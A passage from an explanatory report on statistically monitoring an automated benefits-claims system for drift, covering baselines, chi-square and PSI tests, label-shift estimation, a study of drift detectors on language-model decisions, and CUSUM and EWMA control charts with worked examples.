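A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling the districts and treating them separately. It estimates each district's rate as a weighted average of the district's observed rate and the rate for all districts, p. In a simple version, the weight on the district's observed rate is n / (n + k), where n is its number of decisions and k is p × (1 − p) divided by the variance of the true rates across districts. If the true rates have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, k is 0.0736 / 0.0004 =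 184.

A district has 140 decisions in one week, so its own figures get a weight of 140 / 324 = 0.43. If the system denied 12% of its claims that week and 8% elsewhere, the model's estimate is 0.43 × 12% + 0.57 × 8% = 9.7%. After four weeks at the same rates, the estimate is 11.0%. This weighting reduces false alarms from chance jumps in a small district, but real drift confined to that district takes longer to detect. The office must also estimate how much the districts usually differ, and staff may find an alarm from the model harder to check by hand than one from a plain count.

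### When a model assigns the categories

If a language model chooses each claim's category, its labelling can drift too. In the earlier example, the system denies 24% of home-care claims for round-the-clock care and 4% of the rest. If the model starts putting the round-the-clock claims under "other", the home-care denial rate falls from 8% to 4%, even though every claimant gets the same decision as before.

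A labelling change can also hide real drift. Suppose the system denies 20 extra home-care claims a day and the labelling model moves exactly those claims to "other". Home care then has 480 claims and 40 denials, a denial rate of 8.3%. The drop of 20 claims is within ordinary daily variation. This is a particular risk when one model both labels and decides, because a change in how it processes certain files could alter both results at once.

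The 20 claims in "other" would stand out immediately if that category had been almost empty, but not if it usually receives 1,000 claims a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. The office should therefore keep "other" small and monitor both its share of the claims and its denial rate.

Removing "other" from the list does not solve the problem. The CMS memo that Mulcahy signed has no such code among its denial reasons, but it has a broad one for procedural and administrative denials, which a reviewer might choose when no other reason fits.

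People can check the labels by sorting a sample of files by hand without seeing the model's answers. Under the sample-size formula, it takes about 450 files to detect a rise in disagreements from 5% to 10% with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. About 220 files are enough if the office accepts a false-alarm probability of 5%, which may be reasonable for a monthly check.

The office should draw these files separately from each category. A random sample of 220 from all claims would contain about 11 home-care files. A sample of 220 from an "other" category of 1,000 claims would contain four or five of the 20 misplaced claims, compared with almost none in earlier samples.

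The office can also keep a set of hand-labelled files and run each new version of the labelling model on them. Since the files are the same, any difference in the labels must come from the model. This check would miss problems with new kinds of file, so the office still needs fresh samples. People's labelling habits also change, and mixing some old files into each fresh sample would help to show when they do.

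### Frozen and moving baselines

A frozen baseline covers a fixed period, such as the first three months of the year, until someone replaces it. A moving baseline covers the most recent period, such as the last four weeks. Naveed and colleagues note that the same measurement can lead to different conclusions under different baselines. Monitoring software vendors disagree about which kind to use.

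Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, favours a moving baseline because normal behaviour changes, and a baseline frozen at launch will eventually cause an alarm every day. It suggests collecting data for two to four weeks, then updating the baseline weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

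The claims office would have this problem after the law on relatives' home care changed on 1 July. The denial rate would correctly rise to 12%, and a baseline frozen at 8% would trigger an alarm on a little over half of all days, or about 200 a year. Staff would probably learn to ignore the alarms. If a fault then raised the rate to 16%, they could easily overlook the change from an alarm about every other day to one nearly every day.

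The objection to moving baselines is that a slow drift becomes part of them. Splunk's *Monitor KPI data drift in ITSI*, documentation for another monitoring product, gives the example of a disk that fills over several weeks. The thresholds adjust to the new level each day, so nobody gets a warning until the disk causes a failure.

#### A rise of 0.1 points a week

Suppose the home-care denial rate starts at 8% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. Each week, the office compares the rate with a frozen baseline of 8% and with the average of the previous four weeks.

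| Week | Denial rate | Gap to frozen baseline | Four-week moving baseline | Gap to moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 0.1 points | 8.00% | 0.10 points |
| 4 | 8.4% | 0.4 points | 8.15% | 0.25 points |
| 10 | 9.0% | 1.0 points | 8.75% | 0.25 points |
| 20 | 10.0% | 2.0 points | 9.75% | 0.25 points |
| 40 | 12.0% | 4.0 points | 11.75% | 0.25 points |

The gap to the moving baseline stops growing at 0.25 points because the four earlier weeks are on average 2.5 weeks old. The office decides 3,500 home-care claims a week, so the weekly rate has a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92 / 3,500), or 0.46 points. The four-week average also varies by chance, so the standard deviation of the difference is 0.46 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.51 points. At a false-alarm probability of 0.001, an alarm requires a difference of 3.09 × 0.51 = 1.6 points.

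With a true gap of 0.25 points, that happens in about one week in 200, so the average wait for an alarm is roughly four years or more. By then the system would be denying over a quarter of home-care claims.

An alarm requires the rate to differ from the frozen baseline by 1.4 points, and the difference grows every week. The first alarm comes after about 11 weeks on average, when the rate is about 9.1%.

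#### Changing the length or position of the window

A longer moving baseline increases the gap, but no length suits every drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), an evaluation of detection methods, notes that large windows may miss rapid drifts and small ones may miss gradual changes.

Hinder and colleagues also describe a growing window, which keeps its starting point and adds new data. If the office began with a year of data at 8%, the growing baseline would have reached only 8.9% by week 40 of the drift, leaving a gap of 3.1 points. But it would adapt just as slowly to a legitimate change. A year after the rate rose to 12% on 1 July, the baseline would still be 10%.

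The baseline can also leave out the most recent data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) to detect disease outbreaks. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, the C1 version of EARS compares each count with the mean of the seven before it. The C2 version skips the two counts just before the one being tested and uses the mean of the seven before those.

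If home-care denials jumped from 40 to 60 a day, the C1 baseline on the third day would include two of the high counts and average 45.7, while the C2 baseline would still be 40. Leaving out the most recent counts helps little when the drift is slow. *FluBreaks*, a study of flu searches on Google, used a four-week version of C2 that skips the latest week. Doing the same at the claims office would widen the gap between the current week and the baseline from 0.25 to 0.35 points, but an alarm requires a gap of about 1.6 points.

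### Weekdays and seasons

Rates often follow a weekly pattern. Suppose the system denies 9% of home-care claims on weekdays and 5.5% at weekends, because hospitals send their more complicated claims during the week. The average is still 8%, and with 500 claims every day, the system usually denies about 45 claims on a weekday and 27.5 on a weekend day.

A single limit of 59 denials works badly for both weekdays and weekends. On weekdays, ordinary variation reaches it about one day in 50, causing a false alarm about every ten weeks. At weekends, a four-point rise brings the average to only 47.5 denials, so the count reaches 59 on about one day in 20. A separate weekend limit would be 43, and the same rise would set off the alarm on more than three weekend days in four.

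*Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* used one series of counts for weekdays and another for weekends and federal holidays. Comparing whole weeks also removes the day-of-week pattern, but it delays the alarm.

Yearly patterns are harder to handle because each season comes only once a year. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises collecting data that include seasonal variation. The two to four weeks in AWS's guidance on agents are too short to capture it. A new system may have no suitable baseline until it has run for a year, and even then one winter may differ from the next.

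*Baseline type*, from another monitoring vendor, Fiddler, recommends a moving baseline for seasonal patterns and a fixed one for most other uses. A moving baseline reduces seasonal false alarms because it adjusts to gradual change, but this also hides slow drift. If a denial rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week from September to December, the rise looks the same whether it comes from the season or a fault. Comparing December with the previous December could distinguish the two, provided the rules and cases have stayed similar.

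### A baseline that already contains the fault

Neither kind of baseline helps if the system was wrong from the start, as Michigan's MiDAS was. If people made the decisions before the system arrived, their past decisions can serve as an earlier baseline, although those people may have made systematic mistakes too.

The office can also have reviewers decide a random sample of baseline files without seeing the system's decisions. Unlike asking them whether each denial is defensible, this produces a second denial rate to compare with the system's. Suppose the system denied 24 of 300 home-care files, and the reviewers approved 12 of those 24 and denied none that the system approved. If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, all 12 would be in the same direction about once in 2,000 times. The reviewers are therefore more lenient than the system, and the office has to decide which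 of them applied the criteria as intended.

A frozen baseline may also contain the beginning of a slow drift. Comparing its first half with its second half is a simple check, though it has little power in categories with few decisions.

### Using both baselines

Arize's *Set up Drift Monitors*, also vendor documentation, recommends a moving baseline for sudden drift and a fixed one for gradual drift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of e-commerce data, used a moving baseline on one dataset and a fixed one on another, partly because the fixed one required less computing. Because the datasets differed, the study does not show which baseline would have detected a given drift sooner.

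An office that runs both learns something from the combination of alarms:

| Moving baseline | Frozen baseline | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change in the last few weeks |
| No alarm | Alarm | A slow drift, or an older change that nobody has corrected or approved |
| Alarm | No alarm | A return to the usual rate, for example after a repair |

After a sudden rise from 8% to 12%, the four-week baseline reaches 12% within four weeks and its alarm stops, even if nobody has investigated. With the frozen baseline, the alarm continues until someone investigates.

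For that reason, the office should replace the frozen baseline only when a named person has found the cause of the change, judged it legitimate and written down why. It should also keep the old baselines. If staff approve eight rises of half a point each and compare the rate only with the latest baseline, the denial rate can rise from 8% to 12% without anyone approving a four-point rise.

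## Comparing today's mix of decisions with the usual one

On the first day of the drift, the claims office's system approves 390 home-care claims, refers 50 and denies 60. The baseline predicts 410 approvals, 50 referrals and 40 denials. The office needs both a significance test, to judge whether chance could explain the difference, and a distance measure, to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

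### The chi-square test

The three-sigma limit uses only the number of denials. The chi-square test, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900, compares all the outcomes at once. For each outcome, the office squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count. It then adds the results to get χ² (chi-square).

| Outcome | Expected | Observed | Difference | Contribution to χ² |
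|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 410 | 390 | −20 | 400 / 410 = 0.98 |
| Referred | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Denied | 40 | 60 | +20 | 400 / 40 = 10.00 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 0 | 10.98 |

Squaring prevents increases and decreases from cancelling out. Dividing by the expected count adjusts for larger counts fluctuating more, so 20 extra denials contribute about ten times as much as 20 missing approvals.

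How large χ² gets by chance depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary independently. Three outcomes have two degrees of freedom, because the total is fixed at 500 and any two counts determine the third. If nothing has changed, χ² with two degrees of freedom averages 2. It reaches a value x or more with probability e^(−x/2). For 10.98, this probability is e^(−5.49), or about 0.004.

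The p-value is the probability, if nothing has changed, of getting a result at least as far from the expected one as the observed result. A result is statistically significant if its p-value is below a limit the office chose in advance, often 0.05 or 0.01.

An unchanged system would produce a p-value as low as 0.004 about once in 240 days. If the office tested home care every day for ten years and had one real drift in that time, it would get about 15 false alarms at this limit, so most of its alarms would be false. A p-value of 0.004 therefore does not mean there is a 0.4% chance that nothing has changed.

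How the office groups outcomes also affects the result. If it compares denials with everything else, the p-value falls to 0.001, because the unchanged referrals no longer add a degree of freedom. If it combines referrals and denials as "not approved", the p-value rises to 0.02. A test of denials alone detects this drift best, but it would miss a change from approvals to referrals.

The calculation assumes independent decisions at fixed rates, so overdispersion makes the p-values too small. It also needs large enough counts. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) gives the usual rule of at least five expected cases per outcome. A district that expects 1.6 denials among its 20 daily home-care claims would have to combine four days of claims or use a permutation test, which estimates the p-value by repeatedly shuffling cases between the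 two periods.

### Measuring the size of a change

χ² grows with the number of claims. If the system decided 50,000 claims with the same shares as today's 500, χ² would be 1,098 instead of 10.98. Distance measures use only the shares, so they would stay the same. In the table, p is an outcome's usual share, q is its share today and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Measure | Calculation | Home care today |
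|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | Sum of (q − p) × ln(q / p) | 0.018 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Half the sum of p × ln(p / m) + q × ln(q / m), where m is the average of p and q | 0.0023 |
| Total variation | Half the sum of the changes in share, ignoring their signs | 0.04 |
| Largest change in share | The biggest single change, ignoring its sign | 0.04 |

Total variation is the proportion of decisions that would have to change to turn one mix into the other, here 20 out of 500. With three outcomes, it always equals the largest single change, because one outcome has to balance the other two. With more categories, the two measures can differ. If two reason codes each gain 4 percentage points and two others each lose 4, total variation is 0.08 and the largest change is 0.04.

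Both measures treat a rise from 8% to 12% the same as a rise from 50% to 54%. PSI gives more weight to changes in rare outcomes because it uses the ratio of the shares. For home care, the fall in approvals contributes −0.04 × ln(0.78 / 0.82) = 0.002, and the rise in denials contributes 0.04 × ln(0.12 / 0.08) = 0.016.

PSI comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether current applicants resemble those whose records they used to build a scoring model. Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026) describes it as the standard tool for monitoring drift after such a model goes live. The article also notes that PSI equals the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between two distributions in each direction. A Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value depends on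 which comes first. For home care, the two divergences are 0.0086 and 0.0096.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that PSI becomes infinite if an outcome occurs in one period and never in the other. That could happen if an update stopped the system from referring any claims. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each period with the average of the two. For small changes, it is about an eighth of PSI, according to Karasan and Hekimoğlu, so an office that switches between the two measures needs a different threshold.

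Significance tests based on the two measures perform similarly. In simulations with 200 cases in each sample, Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that the Jensen-Shannon test detected 27% of changes and the PSI test 32%. The Jensen-Shannon test's false-alarm rate was closer to the intended 5%.

### The customary PSI bands

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means the population is stable, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 means the population has shifted. Home care's 0.018 is well inside the stable band, even though the system is denying 50% more claims than usual. If all the extra denials replace approvals, the denial rate has to reach 18.4% before PSI reaches 0.1, and 25.7% before it reaches 0.25.

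*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the bands to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Lewis introduced the name PSI and gave the bands in an example, without relating them to sample size or to a particular amount of change. A value in the highest band meant a lender might need to rebuild its model. Rebuilding is expensive, so a lender could reasonably tolerate changes that would concern a claims office.

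PSI also depends on the number of groups. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) considers a population split into ten equal groups. If one group shrinks from 10% to 5% and another grows from 10% to 15%, PSI is 0.055. If all ten groups change, alternating between 5% and 15%, PSI is 0.275 and the population counts as shifted. But if each pair of neighbouring groups is merged, the five resulting groups each still hold 20% of the population, and PSI is zero.

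#### How PSI varies by chance

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, pointed out that the bands were in use without reference to their error rates. He and Joshua Naranjo later published the distribution that PSI follows when nothing has changed. If B is the number of outcomes, m the number of baseline decisions and n the number of current ones, PSI is approximately

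χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom × (1/m + 1/n).

The link with chi-square comes from the logarithm. When q is close to p, ln(q / p) is approximately (q − p) / p, so each term of PSI becomes approximately (q − p)² / p. The chi-square test adds up these same terms and multiplies the sum by n. The factor 1/m + 1/n appears because both sets of shares vary by chance.

Suppose the home-care baseline contains four weeks of claims. Then m is 14,000, n is 500 and the factor is 0.00207. An unchanged system has an average PSI of about 0.004, and a PSI above 0.0124 is significant at 0.05. Today's PSI of 0.018 has a p-value of about 0.012, which is higher than the chi-square test's 0.004, mainly because the approximation to the logarithm is poor when a share grows by half.

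With this many claims, chance would practically never push PSI to 0.1. Du Pisanie and Visagie ran a million simulations without any change at each of several sample sizes from 1,000 upwards, and PSI did not reach 0.1 once. In small samples the bands have the opposite problem. With 50 cases in ten groups and a baseline known exactly, the formula gives an average PSI of 9/50, or 0.18, when nothing has changed. (Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, got false alarms from PSI on all 30 days of a test with batches of 50.)

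Potgieter and colleagues simulated ten equal groups and counted how often PSI reached 0.25, the level for rebuilding a model:

| Cases | No change | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

They count the low figures in the last column as failures to react to a moderate shift. That seems a little harsh, since a true value of 0.1 is below the threshold and a precise estimate should fall below it too. But the same shift would lead a lender with 50 cases to rebuild its model more than half the time, and a lender with 500 cases almost never.

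### When a trivial change is significant

A significance test avoids the fixed bands, but with enough decisions it will detect changes that hardly matter. In 100 days the office decides a million claims and usually denies 80,000. The standard deviation of the number of denials is √(1,000,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or 271. If the system denies 81,000, the denial rate rises only from 8.0% to 8.1%, but the count is 3.7 standard deviations above the average. The p-value is about 0.0002, lower than the 0.004 for home care.

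The test's assumptions also matter more in a sample this large. A slight seasonal change, or a few more equipment claims than usual, could easily move the rate by 0.1 percentage points. The test would correctly detect the change, but staff would have little reason to investigate it.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), by Eric Breck and colleagues, describes a system that checks the much larger datasets used by Google's machine-learning models. To compare two sets of data, the engineers chose to measure the largest change in any category's share rather than use a chi-square test. One advantage is that a limit such as "no share may change by more than one percentage point" means the same thing for a thousand records as for a billion, whereas a chi-square test becomes more sensitive as the data grow.

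Potgieter and colleagues also favour the largest change, in their case for banks, because staff can interpret it directly and it isolates the worst-affected category.

However, looking only at the largest change doesn't account for chance. A district that decides 20 home-care claims a day and usually denies 8% of them would expect one or two denials a day. Four denials would raise the rate to 20%, but an unchanged system would deny four or more claims on about one day in 14.

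### Requiring significance and a minimum size

A simple solution is to raise an alarm only if the change is statistically significant and at least a certain size. The table uses a significance limit of 0.01 and a minimum change of two percentage points in any outcome's share. The district's p-value comes from the binomial distribution because its counts are too small for the chi-square test.

| Decisions | Denial rate | p-value | Significant? | Two points or more? | Alarm? |
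|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care, one day (500) | 8% to 12% | 0.004 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All claims, 100 days (1,000,000) | 8.0% to 8.1% | 0.0002 | Yes | No | No |
| One district, one day (20) | 8% to 20% | 0.07 | No | Yes | No |

The two-point minimum makes no difference for a single day of home-care claims. If the system replaces approvals with denials, a change has to be about 3.7 points to be significant at 0.01, so every significant change already exceeds the minimum. The minimum starts to matter at about 1,700 claims, or three and a half days' worth.

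The office should base the minimum on the consequences for claimants. A change of two percentage points affects ten people a day among home-care claims, but 200 among all claims. A minimum set in percentage points can also miss a large relative increase in a rare outcome. If the system usually referred 0.5% of visit claims for a fraud investigation and began to refer 1.5%, three times as many people would face an investigation, but the change would be only one point. For rare outcomes, the office could set a limit on the relative increase as well.

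#### Testing whether a change exceeds the minimum

The combined rule establishes that the denial rate has changed and that the observed change is at least two points, but the true change could still be smaller than that. An office that wants evidence of a change larger than two points has to test against a denial rate of 10% instead of 8%.

At a 10% denial rate, the system would deny an average of 50 home-care claims a day, with a standard deviation of 6.7. Today's 60 denials are 1.5 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, so one day is not enough to establish drift. If the system keeps denying 60 a day, it will have denied 300 claims after five days, compared with an average of 250 and a standard deviation of 15, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004.

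Du Pisanie and Visagie proposed this kind of test for credit scoring, allowing a range of acceptable changes from the baseline instead of requiring an exact match. Potgieter and colleagues developed a version with two tolerances. Their statistic is χ² divided by the number of cases, and they calculate its thresholds from the worst combination of changes that each tolerance allows. A bank uses the result to decide whether to continue using its model, monitor it more closely or rebuild it.

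However, the tolerance they suggest shrinks as the sample grows, because it is a multiple (0.7 in their examples) of the smallest standard deviation among the category shares. For 500 home-care claims, the tolerance would be about 0.85 points. For a million decisions with the same shares, it would be 0.02 points, and a rise of 0.1 points would again cause an alarm. The method also works with a fixed tolerance, which would suit the claims office better.

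### Estimating the true mix from the decisions

A change in the decision mix may come from a change in the claims. In 2018 Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola published a method that uses only a classifier's answers to calculate how much the mix of true classes has changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* calls the method black-box shift estimation because the user doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

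The method relies on a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. For every answer i,

share of answer i = Σ (probability of answer i for true class j × share of true class j),

where the sum runs over all the true classes. The user observes the shares of the answers and estimates the probabilities from older cases whose true classes are known. This leaves one equation for each answer, with the shares of the true classes as the unknowns. In matrix notation, if C is the table of probabilities, μ the shares of the answers and s the shares of the true classes, then μ = C × s and s = C⁻¹ × μ.

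Suppose the office's system denies 82% of the home-care claims that the criteria exclude and wrongly denies 2% of the claims they cover. If s is the share of claims that the criteria exclude, the denial rate is 0.82 × s + 0.02 × (1 − s), which simplifies to 0.02 + 0.80 × s. The usual denial rate of 8% corresponds to s = 7.5%, and a rate of 12% to s = 12.5%.

The estimate depends on three assumptions:

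- The claims within each true class are the same as before, and only the shares of the classes have changed.
- Every class in the new data also occurred in the old data.
- The classifier's answers differ enough between classes for the equations to have one solution. If the system denied 10% of both kinds of claim, the denial rate would say nothing about the mix.

The classifier must also be unchanged. In the running example, the system has become stricter, so the calculation would wrongly attribute the extra denials to a rise in excluded claims. Before using the method, the office would have to run the system again on a frozen set of cases and confirm that it still gave the same answers.

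The office can detect a change in the answers, whatever its cause, by using a chi-square test to compare today's share of each answer with its usual share. It needs known true classes only to estimate the new mix.

*Failing Loudly*, published the following year by Stephan Rabanser, Stephan Günnemann and Lipton, compared ways of detecting changes in data. The researchers altered sets of images, reduced each image to a smaller set of numbers and tested whether the distribution of those numbers had changed. The best approach overall used numbers from a classifier they had already trained. These studies predate the use of language models for routine decisions, but both ideas are still used.

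### An experiment with language models

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) tested such detectors on streams of decisions by language models, which chose from a list of options and gave a probability for each. The stream experiment used two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, with about 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned both on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the tone of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions, and answering science questions.

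Each stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 items of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a changed source. The researchers simulated 50 streams for every source and level of severity, with four kinds of change:

- a new subject area, such as customers' banking questions
- new classes, with many requests that fitted none of the options offered
- different class shares, with some news topics much more common than others
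- altered options, for instance in a different order or with different wording

Five of the six detectors used the model's confidence or its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. Four of these added up small deviations over time (cumulative sums), and the fifth compared distributions in windows of 25 items. The sixth detector counted the model's answers in windows of 50 items and applied a chi-square test to the counts. The researchers set each alarm level by simulation so that no more than 5% of unchanged streams would cause a false alarm.

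The table gives the percentage of streams in which each detector raised an alarm when all later items came from the changed source. The first figure in each cell is for the smaller model and the second is for the larger one.

| Signal | New subject area | New classes | Class shares | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
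| Spread of probabilities (entropy) | 33 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
| Distance between embeddings | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Combined risk score, cumulative sum | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Combined risk score, windows | 97 / 99 | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 31 / 33 | 3 / 7 |
| Counts of answers, chi-square | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

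The chi-square test detected 95% and 99% of the changes in class shares, after about 36 items on average. When only half of the later items came from the changed source, it detected 80% and 86%. The other detectors detected 0 to 1% in either case, because each news item looked ordinary and the models were as confident as before.

This doesn't contradict *Failing Loudly*, whose best method also used a classifier's probabilities but kept a separate one for each class. The confidence signals in the new experiment reduced the probabilities to a single number, which didn't show which class the model favoured.

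The chi-square test's false-alarm rates were 6% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one, both above the 5% target. Saeed and colleagues describe their calibration as somewhat optimistic. The rates are also per stream, and an office's decision stream continues indefinitely.

#### Change without more errors

The researchers report that accuracy did not fall when the class shares changed, so the alarms were evidence of change and not of more errors. The smaller model was right on 90.1% and 89.0% of items in the two versions of the unequal news data, compared with 78.5% of the ordinary items.

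The larger model's accuracy was 91.3% and 87.4%, compared with an ordinary figure of 91.4%. The second result, from the version with the most unequal classes, is 4 points below the ordinary figure. The comparison is also loose, because the ordinary figure averages four tasks and sorting news is easier than most of them. That difference could hide a drop in accuracy on news items.

The alarms were sometimes useful. After an alarm from the chi-square test or the embedding detector, the system left more of the uncertain items unanswered. With the most unequal news data, the share of streams in which more than 10% of the larger model's answers were wrong fell from 20% to zero. In the data with new classes, however, the same precaution raised this share from 20% to 38% for the smaller model.

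#### How far the results apply to the claims office

The change in class shares was a change in the mix of cases, while the drift in home care is a change in how the system treats the same claims. Altering the options is closer to the home care drift because it resembles an edit to the system's instructions. The chi-square test was also the best detector of altered options, but it missed about a third of these changes and took an average of roughly 90 items to detect the rest.

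The main result is open to some doubt because the preprint does not specify whether the ordinary items in the news streams were all news. If they came from all four tasks, the change of task may have caused some of the alarms. The experiment also covered only small models and artificial changes. A larger model would probably also miss a common topic becoming more common, because the individual items would still look ordinary.

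The changes in class shares were also much larger than the drift in home care. The researchers used imbalance ratios of 10 and 100, so the most common topic had 10 or 100 times as many items as the rarest. The home-care drift would raise the average number of denials in a window of 50 claims from 4 to 6. The standard deviation is 1.9, so a single window would usually look normal.

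## Adding up small deviations over time

If the home-care denial rate rises from 8% to 12%, the three-sigma limit on daily denials detects the change in about two days. If the rate rises only to 9%, the office issues five extra denials a day, and the same limit takes about seven weeks to detect the change. Charts that combine evidence from many days can detect the smaller rise in about two weeks without causing more false alarms.

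### A chart that treats each day separately

The American engineer Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924. His chart for proportions, the p-chart, plots the share of cases with a certain outcome and raises an alarm when the share is outside

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the usual share and n is the number of cases that day. The three-sigma limit of 59 denials is the upper limit of this chart for a day with 500 claims. Because n is in the formula, the chart also works when the number of claims varies. The upper limit is 12.1% for a day with 400 claims, 11.6% for 500 and 11.3% for 600.

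The average run length is the average time to an alarm. If each day has the same probability of an alarm, a, the average run length is 1/a days. An unchanged system denies 59 or more home-care claims on 0.19% of days, so a false alarm occurs about once in 520 days. The bell curve gives 740 days for a three-sigma limit, but counts of fairly rare outcomes have slightly more high values than a bell curve predicts. At a denial rate of 9%, the daily probability of an alarm is 2.04% and the average run length is 49 days. Half of the waits at that rate are shorter than 34 days, and one in ten is longer than 112.

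The p-chart is slow because each point uses only one day's data. If the system denied 52 claims every day for ten days, the chart would not raise an alarm, even though the total of 520 denials would be more than six standard deviations above the usual 400.

### The cumulative sum

The British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954. Each day, the office takes the number of denials, subtracts a fixed reference value and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the office sets it back to zero:

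Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of denials on day t, k is the reference value and S₀ is 0. An alarm sounds when the sum reaches a threshold, h.

The reference value, k, should be about halfway between the usual average and the average after the change the office wants to detect. For a rise from 40 to 45 denials a day, k is 42.5. The sum then tends to fall by 2.5 a day while the average is still 40, and to rise by 2.5 a day once it reaches 45, a denial rate of 9%. A threshold of 33 gives about one false alarm every 530 days, close to the p-chart's one every 520.

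### The moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, also uses past days but gradually forgets them:

zₜ = λ × xₜ + (1 − λ) × zₜ₋₁

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest day's count. If λ is 0.1, today's count has a weight of 0.1, yesterday's has 0.09 and the previous day's has 0.081. If λ is 1, the average is just today's count, so the chart is the same as the daily one.

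Averaging multiplies the standard deviation by √(λ / (2 − λ)), which is 0.23 when λ is 0.1. For home care, the standard deviation falls from 6.07 to 1.39 denials. Setting the limit at 43.62 denials, which is 2.6 of these smaller standard deviations above the average, gives roughly the same false-alarm rate as the other two charts.

### Ten days by hand

In this invented example, the home-care denial rate rises from 8% to 9% on day 3. The moving average starts at 40.

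| Day | Denials | Denials − 42.5 | CUSUM (alarm at 33) | EWMA (alarm above 43.62) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | −4.5 | 0 | 39.80 |
| 2 | 43 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 40.12 |
| 3 | 50 | +7.5 | 8.0 | 41.11 |
| 4 | 44 | +1.5 | 9.5 | 41.40 |
| 5 | 47 | +4.5 | 14.0 | 41.96 |
| 6 | 52 | +9.5 | 23.5 | 42.96 |
| 7 | 41 | −1.5 | 22.0 | 42.77 |
| 8 | 49 | +6.5 | 28.5 | 43.39 |
| 9 | 45 | +2.5 | 31.0 | 43.55 |
| 10 | 48 | +5.5 | 36.5 | 44.00 |

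On day 1 the sum would be −4.5, so the office sets it to zero. On day 7 the count is below the reference value, so the sum falls slightly, but it keeps most of what it accumulated on earlier days. Both charts raise an alarm on day 10, although no daily count comes near the p-chart's limit of 59. The alarms come sooner than average because these eight days of drift happened to average 47 denials a day instead of 45.

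The CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change. The sum was last at zero on day 1, so the estimated start of the rise is day 2, one day before the actual start. Staff could compare this date with the log of system versions.

### How long each chart takes

After the rise to 9%, the CUSUM has to climb 33 at about 2.5 a day, which takes about 13 days. A formula by the statistician David Siegmund gives a more careful estimate:

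average run length ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

Here d is the average daily movement of the sum, measured in standard deviations of the daily count, and b is the threshold in the same units, plus 1.17. The 1.17 is added because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. At a denial rate of 9%, the standard deviation is 6.40, so d is 2.5 / 6.40 = 0.39 and b is 33 / 6.40 + 1.17 = 6.32. The result is 12.9 days.

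When nothing has changed, d is −0.41 and the formula gives about 660 days. The formula assumes a bell curve, but high counts occur more often than a bell curve predicts, and correcting for this lowers the figure to the 530 days above. The moving average takes roughly as long as the CUSUM to detect the rise, about 12 or 13 days. The office would issue about 245 extra denials before the p-chart's alarm and about 65 before the CUSUM's.

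These figures are approximations that assume independent decisions, and overdispersed counts would need a higher threshold. An office can check its chart by simulation, or by dividing the possible values of the sum into steps and calculating the probability of moving from each step to every other (a Markov chain). Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, recommend the Markov chain. In one of their examples, the two methods gave similar results, but the simulation took about 300 times as long.

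#### What the constants do

Raising the CUSUM's threshold lengthens the time between false alarms much more than it lengthens the detection delay. With a threshold of 38 instead of 33, the average time between false alarms nearly doubles, to about 1,040 days, while the delay at 9% grows from 13 to 15 days. This is because the CUSUM keeps rising at about the same rate when the system is drifting, but needs an increasingly unlikely run of high counts to reach the higher threshold when the system hasn't changed.

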